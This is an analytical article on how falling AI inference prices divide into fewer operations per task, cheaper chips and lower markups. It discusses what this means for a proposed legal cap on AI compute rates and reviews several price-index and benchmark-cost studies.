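# Separating hardware, algorithmic and pricing causes of falling AI inference cost

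## What a token price contains and what a compute rate cap counts

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce output. When a user types a question into a chatbot, computers in a data centre calculate the answer using the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word. Providers charge by the token, with one rate for the tokens a model reads and another for those it writes. When OpenAI first sold access to its GPT-3 model, in June 2020, it charged $60 per million input tokens. Dozens of companies now sell inference, at prices that span four orders of magnitude, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026).

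The arithmetic needed to produce a token is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers held to a fixed precision. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts two operations per parameter for every token, so Meta's Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion parameters, needs about 140 billion operations per token. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the count for those models includes only these active parameters.

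The price of AI work of a given quality has fallen several-fold a year, partly because chips are cheaper, partly because margins are thinner, and partly because models do the same work with fewer operations. If a government tried to restrain AI by limiting its operations per second, only the last of these would weaken the limit, because AI could do more work with the same number of operations.

### The proposal for a rate cap

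A limit of this kind comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at UC Santa Cruz and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) called for hard legal limits on the computation used to train a neural network and on the speed at which it runs. Its worked example left the two limits as N and M. The expanded version, *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), set them at 10²⁷ FLOP for the total computation behind any output and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the rate. His scheme would prohibit anything above either limit until an international agreement lifted the cap.

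The second figure applies to what Aguirre calls the inference compute rate. His appendix, *Compute accounting technical details*, defines this rate for a system that produces a series of outputs as "the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the timed interval" between one output and the next. The compute for an output includes every calculation whose result could have changed that output, whether it ran in the main model, in a second model that checked the first, or in ordinary software. As a shortcut for a single network running steadily, Aguirre allows using the total speed of the cluster of chips that runs it.

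The definition and the shortcut can give different rates. Suppose a data centre serves a million customers, and no customer's request affects another's answer. The definition, read strictly, gives a million small rates, while the shortcut gives one enormous rate. The cap is least ambiguous for a connected system, such as thousands of AI agents that share a project and build on each other's results. In this section, tasks per second under the cap refers to tasks done by a system of that kind.

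Aguirre chose a rate because speed is part of the danger he describes. People cannot meaningfully supervise a system that works dramatically faster than they do, which he compares to running a company where everyone else works at a hundred times your speed. He also says the inference rate limits how quickly groups of AI systems could improve the ways they work together. He counts operations because regulators can measure and verify them, though he grants that computation is a very imperfect proxy for capability and risk. A handful of firms make the chips, and those chips can carry security features that stop them from running without a licence.

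The cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed. Operators would have to start reporting at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which Aguirre equates with roughly 1,000 H100s. He also estimates that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, would have needed something like 10²⁰ FLOP/s to solve the puzzles of the ARC-AGI test as fast as a competent person. In the 2024 essay, which predates models of that kind, he used an illustrative cutoff of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten thousand times lower than the cap.

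Aguirre's estimate of the compute rate needed to match the speed of human text processing, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, looks too high. It relies on a leaked figure of 560 trillion operations per token for the original GPT-4, at about seven tokens a second. By Erdil's count of two operations per parameter, that would take a model with 280 trillion parameters, but Aguirre himself puts the largest models in the trillions. The most likely explanation is that the figure should be 560 billion. If so, a system at the cap could run about 25 million streams of text at human pace, rather than about 25,000.

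Aguirre's rate limit would start at 10²⁰ FLOP/s and be "adjustable as appropriate". An international agency could lower it "to compensate for better algorithms" or raise it if safety guarantees were strong enough. He acknowledges that it might have to come down as cheaper hardware lets more people assemble a system that reaches the limit, which makes the rule harder to police. Better algorithms would also let a system do more without exceeding the limit. He cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and he concedes that if the most capable AI systems improved as quickly, a computation limit would not stay useful for very long.

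An agency that can lower the compute rate cap would need to know how fast to lower it. Prices are the most plentiful evidence of how fast AI gets cheaper, so the agency would benefit from knowing what a token price includes.

### From operations to a price

For any task that a model can finish to a stated standard, the price breaks into four factors:

price per task = tokens per task × operations per token × chip cost per operation carried out × markup

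The markup is the price charged divided by the provider's cost of serving the request. The equation is true by definition because tokens and operations cancel, leaving dollars per task. It treats tokens read and tokens written alike, whereas a fuller version would add up the two kinds separately. The product of the first two factors is operations per task, which is the only part of the price that a cap on operations restricts.

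The third factor hides a further division. A chip costs its owner nearly as much per hour when it idles as when it works flat out, so the cost of an operation depends on how busy the chip is:

chip cost per operation carried out = chip cost per operation of peak capacity ÷ utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak operations per second that it carries out. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) breaks the hourly cost into depreciation, electricity and maintenance. If the provider leases its chips, the hourly cost is the rent. Depreciation depends on how long the chip is assumed to last. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) spreads the purchase price over two years, and assuming a longer life would lower every cost per token roughly in proportion.

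Erdil assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. At full utilisation, with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a million tokens from Llama 3 70B would cost about 8 cents in chip time. Erdil elsewhere assumes 15% utilisation for this model, which raises the cost to 52 cents. The provider Fireworks charged 90 cents, so its markup would be a factor of about 1.7. This agrees with Erdil's conclusion that providers of such models charged less than twice the rental cost of their chips.

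But the 15% utilisation is an assumption. At 10%, the same 90 cents would imply a markup of 1.2, and at 30% a markup of about 3.5. The price determines only the product of the factors, so estimating the markup requires a separate source for the utilisation, and vice versa. In practice the markup also includes any costs left out of the chip cost, such as staff.

Utilisation is often low because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. Before a chip can do the arithmetic for a token, it has to read the model's parameters, and one reading can serve a whole batch of requests. Erdil's simplest case is a model on a single chip, handling short texts. Write N for the number of parameters, p for the bytes each one occupies, b for the number of requests in the batch, B for the bytes the chip can read per second and C for its peak FLOP/s. The chip time per token is then the larger of two quantities:

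reading time = pN ÷ (bB)

arithmetic time = 2N ÷ C

The�time spent reading weights from memory equals the time spent on arithmetic when the batch size is pC ÷ 2B. Below that size, the chip waits on memory, so halving the batch halves utilisation and doubles the cost per operation. Above it, each user waits longer and the cost per operation doesn't fall. Spreading a model over many chips complicates this calculation because the chips must also wait for each other.

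The effect on cost can be large. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran Mixtral 8x7B, a model with 12.9 billion active parameters out of 46.7 billion, on two H100s and varied only how often requests arrived. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request per second and $0.87 at 25 requests per second, a factor of 17.5. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* reports a wider gap for DeepSeek-R1. An eight-chip machine that serves about sixteen users at a comfortable speed uses under 1% of its arithmetic capacity and produces a million tokens for about $21, compared with $0.26 in a 96-chip cluster.

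None of that eightyfold difference would help a system held to a cap on operations carried out, because each token still takes the same number of operations. (The result would be different under a cap that counted the chips' peak capacity, as Aguirre's shortcut seems to, or that treated low-precision arithmetic differently.) Cheaper chips and lower markups would not help either, because they make the allowed operations cost less without allowing more of them.

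### Dividing up a fall in price

Multiplied factors are awkward to share out. Logarithms solve the problem, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If the price falls by some factor, then

log(fall in price) = log(fall in operations per task) + log(fall in chip cost per operation) + log(fall in markup)

and each cause has a share of the total, namely its own logarithm divided by the logarithm of the whole fall. The base of the logarithm makes no difference to the shares.

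In an invented example, a task takes 1,000 tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters, which requires 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Later, a model with 25 billion active parameters does the task equally well in the same number of tokens, so the operations fall to 5 × 10¹³. Meanwhile, the chip cost per operation falls by a factor of 1.4 and competition halves the markup.

| | Before | After | Times lower | Share of the fall |
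|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per task | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹³ | 4 | 57% |
| Chip cost per operation carried out | $4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | $2.86 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.4 | 14% |
| Markup | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 29% |
| Price per 1,000 tasks | $2.40 | $0.21 | 11.2 | 100% |

A customer with a fixed budget can now buy 11.2 times as many tasks. A system running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s could complete 500,000 tasks per second before and can complete 2 million now, four times as many. In logarithms, about 57% of the price fall loosens the cap. (Raising 11.2 to the power 0.57 gives back the 4.)

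If two of the numbers are swapped, so that chip cost falls by a factor of 4 and operations per task by a factor of only 1.4, the price still falls by a factor of 11.2. Someone watching only the price would see no difference, but the capped system goes from 500,000 to 700,000 tasks per second.

If we divide the price fall in dollars, each cause's share depends on the order in which we apply the causes. In the original example, applying the saving in operations first lowers the price from $2.40 to $0.60, so it appears to explain 82% of the total fall. If we apply it last, after the chips and the markup have already brought the price to $0.86, it explains 29%. The logarithmic share is 57% in either order.

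A cause's share of the total fall can also be negative. A model that reasons at length may cost less per token than its predecessor but use far more tokens per task. If operations per token fall by a factor of 4 while tokens per task double, operations per task only halve, so the increase in tokens has a negative share. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by multiplying the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark (a standard test) by their price, which gives the cost of the whole test. A list of token prices would miss the increase in tokens.

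The shares divide up the fall in price but do not establish its causes. A smaller model may be easier for rival companies to host, so one invention could lower both the operations per task and the markup, even though these effects would be counted separately. This does not matter for the cap, which loosens when operations per task fall, whatever else changes.

Outsiders rarely observe all the factors for the same model at once, so researchers estimate each factor's share indirectly, in one of three ways. The first starts with prices, removes the causes of known size, and treats the remainder as an estimate of the saving in operations. Gundlach and colleagues do this by dividing the price trend of open-weight models by the trend in hardware prices. Any company can host open-weight models, so their markups should be thin. The second method subtracts providers' reported costs from their revenue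 to estimate how much of the price is margin. The third calculates the number of operations from a model's active parameters and the tokens it uses on a task, without using prices.

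## Which price decline needs explaining

Researchers who start from prices must first choose which price to track, and their choice affects the cap. Published rates of decline range from 7% a year to a factor of 900 a year. Suppose chips get 1.4 times cheaper each year and markups don't change. If the price of a task falls by a factor of 13 a year, operations per task must be falling by a factor of about 9, compared with only 1.2 if the price falls by a factor of 1.7.

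The rates also come in different units. They are easier to compare as annual factors, meaning the price at the start of a year divided by the price at the end. A price that falls by a fraction f every year has an annual factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f). If it falls by f every quarter, the annual factor is that number raised to the fourth power, so a 50% fall per year is a factor of 2 and a 50% fall per quarter is a factor of 16. A price that falls F-fold over m months has an annual factor of F raised to the power 12 ÷ m. Economists often give the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of the price instead. A fall of r in logs is a factor of eʳ, so a fall of 0.51 is a factor of about 1.7.

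### The cheapest model at a given score

The simplest method is to pick a benchmark score and record, month by month, the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, did this for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), using archived prices for models from OpenAI and Anthropic and for Meta's Llama models hosted by other companies. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only model that could score 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, reached the same score for $0.06, a thousandfold fall, or a factor of 10 a year. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, the price fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or by a factor of 12 a year.

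The best model on sale did not get cheaper in the same way. OpenAI's leading model when Appenzeller wrote, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch. Appenzeller attributes the fall in price at a fixed score to cheaper chips, lower-precision arithmetic, better software, smaller models, better training and competition between hosts, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

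Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, repeated the exercise in March 2025 on six benchmarks. It found annual factors from 9 to 900, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level, fell by a factor of 40 a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, beat its score for $0.12 in December 2024. Those two prices alone give a factor of about 27 a year. The higher figure comes from a trend line through the successive cheapest models, which starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. (Phi 4 scored 53% on the exam and GPT-4 only 33%, so buyers also got a better model than the comparison gives credit for.)

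The factor of 900 a year is extrapolated from seven months of 2024. It comes from the steepest trend in the data, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same exam, which covers four models. The trend line falls about 53-fold over those seven months, which would come to nearly 900-fold if the pace lasted a full year. No price in the data fell 900-fold in a year, and Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines are recent and may not persist. At the slow end, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU fell by a factor of 9 a year over 19 months.

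### The price of a token and the price of an answer

Both of these studies follow the price per token, so they miss differences in how many tokens an answer takes. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on twelve kinds of task, including competition maths, coding and work as an agent. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, in the worst case 28 times more. The list price of Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 80% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, yet the whole set of tasks cost 38% more on Gemini. Gemini must therefore have used roughly seven times as many tokens, assuming a similar mix of tokens read and written. Even when the same model answered the same question, the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7 between runs.

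The number of tokens per answer can also fall, if newer models need fewer tokens or if customers can limit how much a model reasons. The price of an answer then falls faster than the price per token.

Epoch's next study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), measures the cost of an answer directly. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. It finds the cheapest way to reach each score at each date, searching across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. The cheapest option can therefore be a strong model on its lowest reasoning setting rather than a weaker model that reasons at length.

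By this measure, the cost of a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the results and gives rates by subject. Costs fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year in mathematics and 7 to 10 in games. They also fell more slowly the longer a level of performance had been available. The main series starts in 2023, but coarser evidence suggests a similar pace back to November 2021.

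The main example starts with a model in OpenAI's o3 series, released on 31 January 2025, that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. That is a fall of about 80-fold a year, six times the average rate, so the example shows how fast costs can fall rather than how fast they usually do. Costs can also fall unevenly. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, they barely changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026, according to TechSpot (2026).

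Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market and advise against reading their numbers as exact. To gain the full factor of 13, a buyer would have had to switch to the cheapest adequate model and setting every time. Zou's results suggest that a buyer who went by list prices would often have picked the wrong model.

### Price indices for the whole market

Statistical agencies have a similar problem with computers, which improve so fast that last year's product is a poor guide to this year's price. Their two standard tools are matched-model and hedonic indexes. A matched-model index averages price changes for products sold in both periods, so a new product affects it only from its second period on sale. For a hedonic index, agencies use regression to estimate what buyers pay for quality, then calculate how prices would have moved if quality had stayed the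 same.

In its simplest form, the regression behind a hedonic index of AI prices is

log(price) = constant + b × capability + month effect

where b is the rise in log price that goes with one more unit of capability. The month effects trace out the index. With equal weights on every model, the change from one month to the next is

change in month effect = change in average log(price) − b × change in average capability

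Suppose a model costs $10 in both January and June. In June, a rival appears at the same price with one more unit of capability, which normally doubles the price. The matched-model index doesn't move, because the only model sold in both months still costs the same. But the rival's capability would have cost $20 in January, so its buyers pay half as much as they would have then. The hedonic index falls by only 29%, because it averages the rival with the older model, which is still on sale.

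Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, calculated both indices from weekly data on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models from almost every major company. Their hedonic index, which runs from February 2024 to October 2026, falls 71% a year, a factor of about 3.4. It adjusts for capability, speed, the length of text a model can handle, whether it is a reasoning model and whether it is open-weight, and gives more weight to models that process more tokens.

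Price changes on models already on sale explain very little of this decline. Zhang and colleagues' matched-model index falls 14% a year, a factor of 1.2, when every model counts equally. It rises 11% a year when models are weighted by tokens, because two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, launched at promotional prices that their developers later raised. List prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks that models were on sale. Almost all of the hedonic decline came from new models that offered more capability for the money. Buyers took much of the benefit as better models, so the average price they paid per token fell only 17% a year.

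A matched-model index partly separates the causes. A model's parameters stay the same after its release, so the number of operations it needs per token stays about the same too. If its price falls, the cause must be cheaper chip time or a smaller markup. But we can't conclude that these causes lower prices by only 14% a year, because developers rarely revise the price of an old model, and savings on chips may instead reach customers through the launch prices of new ones.

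*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a broader panel of 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, along with 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, matched-model prices fell by 0.07 a year in logs, a factor of 1.07. The hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year, a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 2.4. That 0.51 combines a rise of 0.07 in the average list price with a fall of 0.58 from better models.

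Half of the fall in Zhu's index occurred in February and September 2025, when the panel added models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. An earlier version of the paper reported 0.73 a year because it included August 2026. Zhu dropped that month after finding that its prices came from a different source and that the index's movement that month mostly reflected the change of source. Models with a price in both July and August had a median price change of zero.

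The same thing has happened with microprocessors. Zhu cites 2018 research that found the official matched-model index understated the fall in prices once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of older chips.

### How equal is equal capability?

All of these rates except the matched-model ones depend on a claim that two models are equally good, or that one is better by a certain amount. The evidence for that claim is benchmark scores, which can mislead. If a test's questions were in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model will score higher than it would on comparable new questions. Contamination is more likely when newer models take old tests.

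Zhu checked how much contamination could matter. Most benchmarks cover only some of the models, so the study's capability scale links older and newer models through ten "anchor" benchmarks, each with enough scores from both before and after July 2024. If an anchor works properly, two models of the same capability should do equally well on it whatever year they came out. Zhu could test nine of the anchors, and six failed this check. Contamination would produce this pattern, although models from different years also differ in other ways.

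Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect benchmarks. The ranking of the models was almost identical, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old order and the new. But the price index changed a great deal. The size of the change depends on how the calculation handles uncertainty about each model's capability:

| Treatment of uncertainty | Annual fall in logs, all ten anchors | Annual fall in logs, six removed | Annual factor, before and after |
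|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the plausible range for each model (Zhu's main method) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 1.7 → 1.4 |
| Regression calibration, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average of models from the same month | 0.75 | 0.35 | 2.1 → 1.4 |
| Best estimates taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 2.4 → 1.5 |

The fall slows by 0.40 under regression calibration and by 0.51 when the best estimates are treated as exact (the match with the headline rate of 0.51 is a coincidence). Under Zhu's main method the change is 0.17, with an interval that includes zero, so the data don't establish a slowdown. The random draws in that method are made without using prices, which blurs the relationship between price and capability and reduces the effect of removing anchors. Zhu doesn't know which of the three treatments is correct.

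An index can change this much while the ranking stays the same because it depends on the distances between models as well as their order. With all ten anchors and the best estimates, a model one standard deviation more capable than another typically cost 2.7 times as much. Without the six suspect anchors, it cost only 1.6 times as much. The average capability of the models on sale rose by about the same number of standard deviations either way, but without those anchors each standard deviation added less to the price, so the same progress counted as a smaller fall in price.

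Studies of the cheapest model at a fixed score avoid this problem because they don't need to put a price on the difference between two models, but contamination can still distort their results. If a small, cheap model has memorised part of a test, it will reach the required score earlier than it should. The price will then seem to drop on that date, even though models with the ability the score is meant to measure have not become cheaper. Appenzeller concedes that developers can easily contaminate a model with MMLU questions or train on the test deliberately.

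This error is a problem for anyone who estimates the saving in operations as what remains of a price fall after subtracting the other causes. If the newer model is slightly worse, the remainder includes the effect of the drop in quality, so the estimate mistakes doing easier work for doing the same work with fewer operations.

### Why the rates differ

| Source | What it follows | Period | Annual factor |
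|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Token price of the cheapest model at a fixed MMLU score | Nov 2021 to Nov 2024 | 10 |
| Epoch AI | Token price of the cheapest model at fixed scores on six benchmarks | To March 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest cost per question at fixed scores on five benchmarks | 2023 to 2026 | 13 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hedonic index of token prices, weighted by use | Feb 2024 to Oct 2026 | 3.4 |
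| Zhu | Hedonic index of token prices, unweighted | Jan 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Matched-model index, unweighted | Feb 2024 to Oct 2026 | 1.2 |
| Zhu | Matched-model index, unweighted | Jan 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |

The figure of 13 is for the cheapest adequate model, while 1.7 is an average over everything on sale, including old models that few people would still choose. Zhu's data suggest that this difference explains only a small part of the gap. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest token price fell by a factor of 1.6 a year. Among those above the 75th percentile, it fell by a factor of 2.3, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 4.3.

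The age of the performance standard may matter more. Half the models in Zhu's panel already exceeded the median in January 2025, so cheap models had reached that level before the measurement began. The o3 example, by contrast, starts from a score that was still expensive to achieve. This fits Roodman and Bye's finding that price declines slow as a standard ages.

The rate of decline also depends heavily on which models the index includes. For 56 models with usage records on OpenRouter in 2025, Zhu's hedonic index fell by a factor of 7 a year when all models were weighted equally, and by a factor of about 21 when they were weighted by use. Both estimates have wide intervals and come from a different version of the regression than the headline index. Still, a hedonic index of popular models can fall as fast as the price of the cheapest model at a fixed score. Weighting by use probably also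 explains part of the gap between Zhang and colleagues' 3.4 and Zhu's 1.7, since Zhu's main index gives a little-used model the same weight as one that handles trillions of tokens.

Estimates over short periods are noisier. If Zhu's series started one month later, it would exclude the arrival of DeepSeek-R1 and the annual factor would be 1.5. The estimate also depends on the test, as the gap between mathematics and games shows. Gundlach and colleagues, who also count the tokens a benchmark uses, put the annual factor at 5 to 10.

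Zhu finds no established decline in the cost of a completed task after adjusting for quality, whereas Epoch finds that this cost fell by a factor of 13. Zhu's test is too weak to settle the apparent contradiction. It multiplies each model's price by the number of output tokens the model used on a fixed set of tests, but the token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. The three versions of the index give annual changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48 in logs, with intervals that all include zero. The three versions also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in Epoch's data over the same period. Zhu says the series cannot test Epoch's result.

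The cost per question at a fixed score is the most relevant of these quantities for a cap on operations. It includes the number of tokens an answer takes, and it is the closest to the price per task that divides into operations, chip cost and markup. Epoch's method finds the model and setting with the lowest bill, while the operator of a capped system would look for the model and setting that use the fewest operations. The results can differ, since a model may be cheap only because its provider accepts a thin margin or runs it on cheaper chips.

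## The view that fewer operations explain most of the decline

If AI gets cheaper mainly because models need fewer operations, price trends are a fair guide to how fast a compute rate cap would loosen. The strongest case for this view is the March 2026 version of *The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch, Matthias Mertens and Neil Thompson of MIT. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the operations needed to reach a given benchmark score fall by a factor of about 3 a year. They got this figure by removing the effects of competition and cheaper chips from the fall in price.

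### How the estimate works

Gundlach and colleagues calculate what each model costs on a benchmark using token counts from Epoch AI's tests and prices from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI providers. They took the prices, which run from April 2024 to October 2025, from old copies of the company's website in the Internet Archive. For each model, they use the lowest price from any provider. A change in a model's price counts as a new data point, so the GPQA Diamond sample has 138 prices for 93 models.

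The researchers then fit this regression:

log(cost) = constant + a × logit(score) + b × time

The logit of a score is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It stretches the top of the scale, so that going from 90% to 95% counts as much as going from 50% to 68%. When time is measured in years, the cost of a given score falls by a factor of e⁻ᵇ each year.

For their main estimate, Gundlach and colleagues keep only models on the price-performance frontier. They drop a model if an earlier one scored higher and cost less, because a buyer who wanted the best value would ignore it.

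To control for markups, they repeat the regression using only open-weight models, where competition between hosts should keep markups low. How close to cost the hosts sell is disputed. They then divide the result by 1.43 to account for the fall in chip costs, which they put at 30% a year.

On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year for all frontier models and 4.6 for open-weight ones. On a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the factors were 11.7 and 4.7. Dividing the factor for all models by the factor for open-weight models gives a rough measure of falling markups. Together with the chip trend, that is enough to split each price fall into three parts:

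| | GPQA Diamond: annual factor | Share of the fall in logs | AIME: annual factor | Share of the fall in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.43 | 21% | 1.43 | 15% |
| Lower markups | 1.15 | 9% | 2.5 | 37% |
| Remainder, read as fewer operations | 3.2 | 70% | 3.3 | 48% |
| Whole fall in price | 5.3 | 100% | 11.7 | 100% |

Fewer operations explain most of the decline on GPQA Diamond and just under half of it on AIME. The remainder, which the method attributes to fewer operations, is almost the same on both tests. Prices on AIME fell about twice as fast, but nearly all of the extra fall was in models that are not open-weight, so the method assigns it to markups. The effect of a cap on operations depends on the size of the remainder, not its share of the total. If the remainder is a saving in operations, a system held to a fixed rate of operations could do about ten times as many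 tasks after two years.

The estimates are imprecise. The 90% interval for the remainder is 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME. With the other two factors held fixed, operations could account for 46% to 79% of the fall on GPQA Diamond and 19% to 62% on AIME. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the regression treats every price as an independent observation when several may belong to the same model.

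The markup factors are even less certain, and Gundlach and colleagues give no intervals for them. If we treat the trend for all models and the trend for open-weight models as independent, the markup factor could be from 0.4 to 3.4 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.8 to 8.2 on AIME. The two trends share some models, so the real ranges are likely to be narrower. The gap between the trends may also have causes other than markups. If closed-model developers found operation-saving techniques that open-weight developers didn't have, this method would count the saving as a cut in markups.

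A third benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, tests models on real software problems, but its frontier has only 13 data points. The estimated price decline is a factor of 4.7 per year, with an interval from 0.7 to 32. A factor below 1 would mean that prices rose. Almost all the models that Epoch tested on this benchmark were closed, so there is no open-weight trend to compare.

The rate of decline also varies with the score being matched. On GPQA Diamond, the price of matching the highest-scoring group of models fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of matching the lowest-scoring group fell by a factor of 1.7. After allowing for cheaper chips, the 1.7 figure leaves a factor of 1.2 for markups and operations together. The cost of achieving the best score available at the time rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 a year, because the leading models were larger and reasoned at greater length.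 A capped system would therefore complete old tasks faster but use more of its allowance for each new ability.

### An earlier estimate with the same chips

In an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues didn't need a chip trend because they used only the prices that providers charged in mid-2025 for old and new models. All the hosts were running on current chips, so cheaper hardware couldn't explain why newer open-weight models cost less than older ones with similar scores.

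They measured quality with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When they grouped open-weight models by score and followed the cheapest in each group, the price fell by a factor of 7 to 28 a year, with an average of about 12. A single regression on all the open-weight models gave a factor of 3 to 4. A method with no chip trend still finds a large decline, which is some support for their view.

But the design has its own bias, because comparing the price of an old model with that of a popular new one would overstate the saving in operations. An old model in mid-2025 probably had few users, and a host with few requests can't fill large batches, so it has to charge more per token.

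### The choice of models

The frontier restriction has a large effect on the result. It keeps 35 of the 72 open-weight data points on GPQA Diamond and 30 of the 55 on AIME. With all of them included, the remainder shrinks on AIME and disappears on GPQA Diamond:

| Open-weight sample | Annual factor after removing chip costs | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, frontier only | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 |
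| GPQA Diamond, all models | 0.85 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| AIME, frontier only | 3.3 | 1.4 to 7.9 |
| AIME, all models | 1.9 | 0.96 to 3.6 |

A factor of 0.85 would mean that the operations needed for a given score rose by 18% a year. The interval includes 1, so the data are consistent with no change, but its upper end is far below 3.2.

Splitting the price fall the same way with unrestricted samples reverses the conclusion on GPQA Diamond. The price then falls by a factor of 3.8. On a log scale, operations account for −12% of that fall, chips for 27%, and the gap between all models and open-weight ones for 85%. On AIME, the share for operations drops from 48% to 32%.

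The lowest price of an old model sometimes rises because a cheap host stops offering it. Gundlach and colleagues reasonably left these increases out, since they don't mean that the technology got worse. Leaving them out biases the unrestricted sample towards falling prices. This makes the result on GPQA Diamond harder to dismiss, because the sample still shows almost no price decline beyond that of chips.

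Gundlach and colleagues prefer the frontier for two reasons. First, buyers who care about value will choose the cheapest model that is good enough. Second, developers build many models for purposes that these benchmarks don't measure, such as fast responses or other skills, so a model that looks like poor value on GPQA Diamond may be good value elsewhere. The earlier post adds that companies release some models for prestige or research. Its authors concede that they do "not quite know" why prices across all open-weight models fall so much more slowly in a competitive market. They suspected that models with weak scores might be better at coding, but adding a coding benchmark to the regression didn't help much.

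The argument about buyers applies even more strongly to a cap on operations per second. An operator under the cap would look for the most efficient model and ignore the rest, so it matters little to the cap if the average open-weight model is wasteful.

Choosing record-setters can produce a falling trend even when nothing has improved. Suppose a market has no technical progress, and equally good models come out at random prices that typically differ from the average by a factor of 2.7. Early models join the frontier easily because they have few predecessors to beat, but later ones must be unusually cheap. The cheapest of the first ten would cost, on average, about 4.7 times less than the first one, which would look like progress in a regression on the frontier. The next twenty models would lower the record by a further factor of only 1.7.

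Some of that decline would be useful to a capped operator. If prices differ because some models need fewer operations, a new record is a real saving, even if it comes from having more models to choose from. But a model can also reach the frontier through a temporary discount or a lucky test score. The frontier is the right thing to measure, but this method probably overstates how fast it moves. The overstatement should have been largest early on, when there were few models, so a trend fitted to 18 months of data is a risky basis for a forecast.

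### What else is in the remainder

Gundlach and colleagues seem to have made a small mistake in removing the effect of chips, though it weakens the case for their own view. Their source is Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024). If performance per dollar rises by 30%, a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations, so each one costs 23% less. Gundlach and colleagues treat each operation as costing 30% less, so they divide by 1.43 rather than 1.3.

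If chips improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, the remainder rises to 3.5 on GPQA Diamond and 3.6 on AIME, and the share explained by fewer operations rises to 76% and 52%. A newer series from Epoch AI shows chips improving by 49% a year, which would lower the remainder to 3.1 on both tests. The choice of models affects the results much more than any of these corrections.

A more serious problem is that the chip trend measures only what hardware could do at full speed. Epoch AI calculates it from the price of a server with eight chips, divided by eight and adjusted for inflation. The trend leaves out utilisation, so what remains after dividing by it is a product:

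remainder = fall in operations per task × rise in utilisation × fall in hosts' markups × any other saving or error

If the utilisation of open-weight hosts rose from 10% to 15% in a year, a 3.2-fold remainder would include only a 2.1-fold saving in operations. If utilisation doubled, the saving would be 1.6-fold. Changes of this size are plausible, because in Patil's tests on one pair of chips, the cost of a token varied 17-fold depending only on how often requests arrived. Demand for open-weight models also grew quickly over the period, which would have helped hosts fill their batches.

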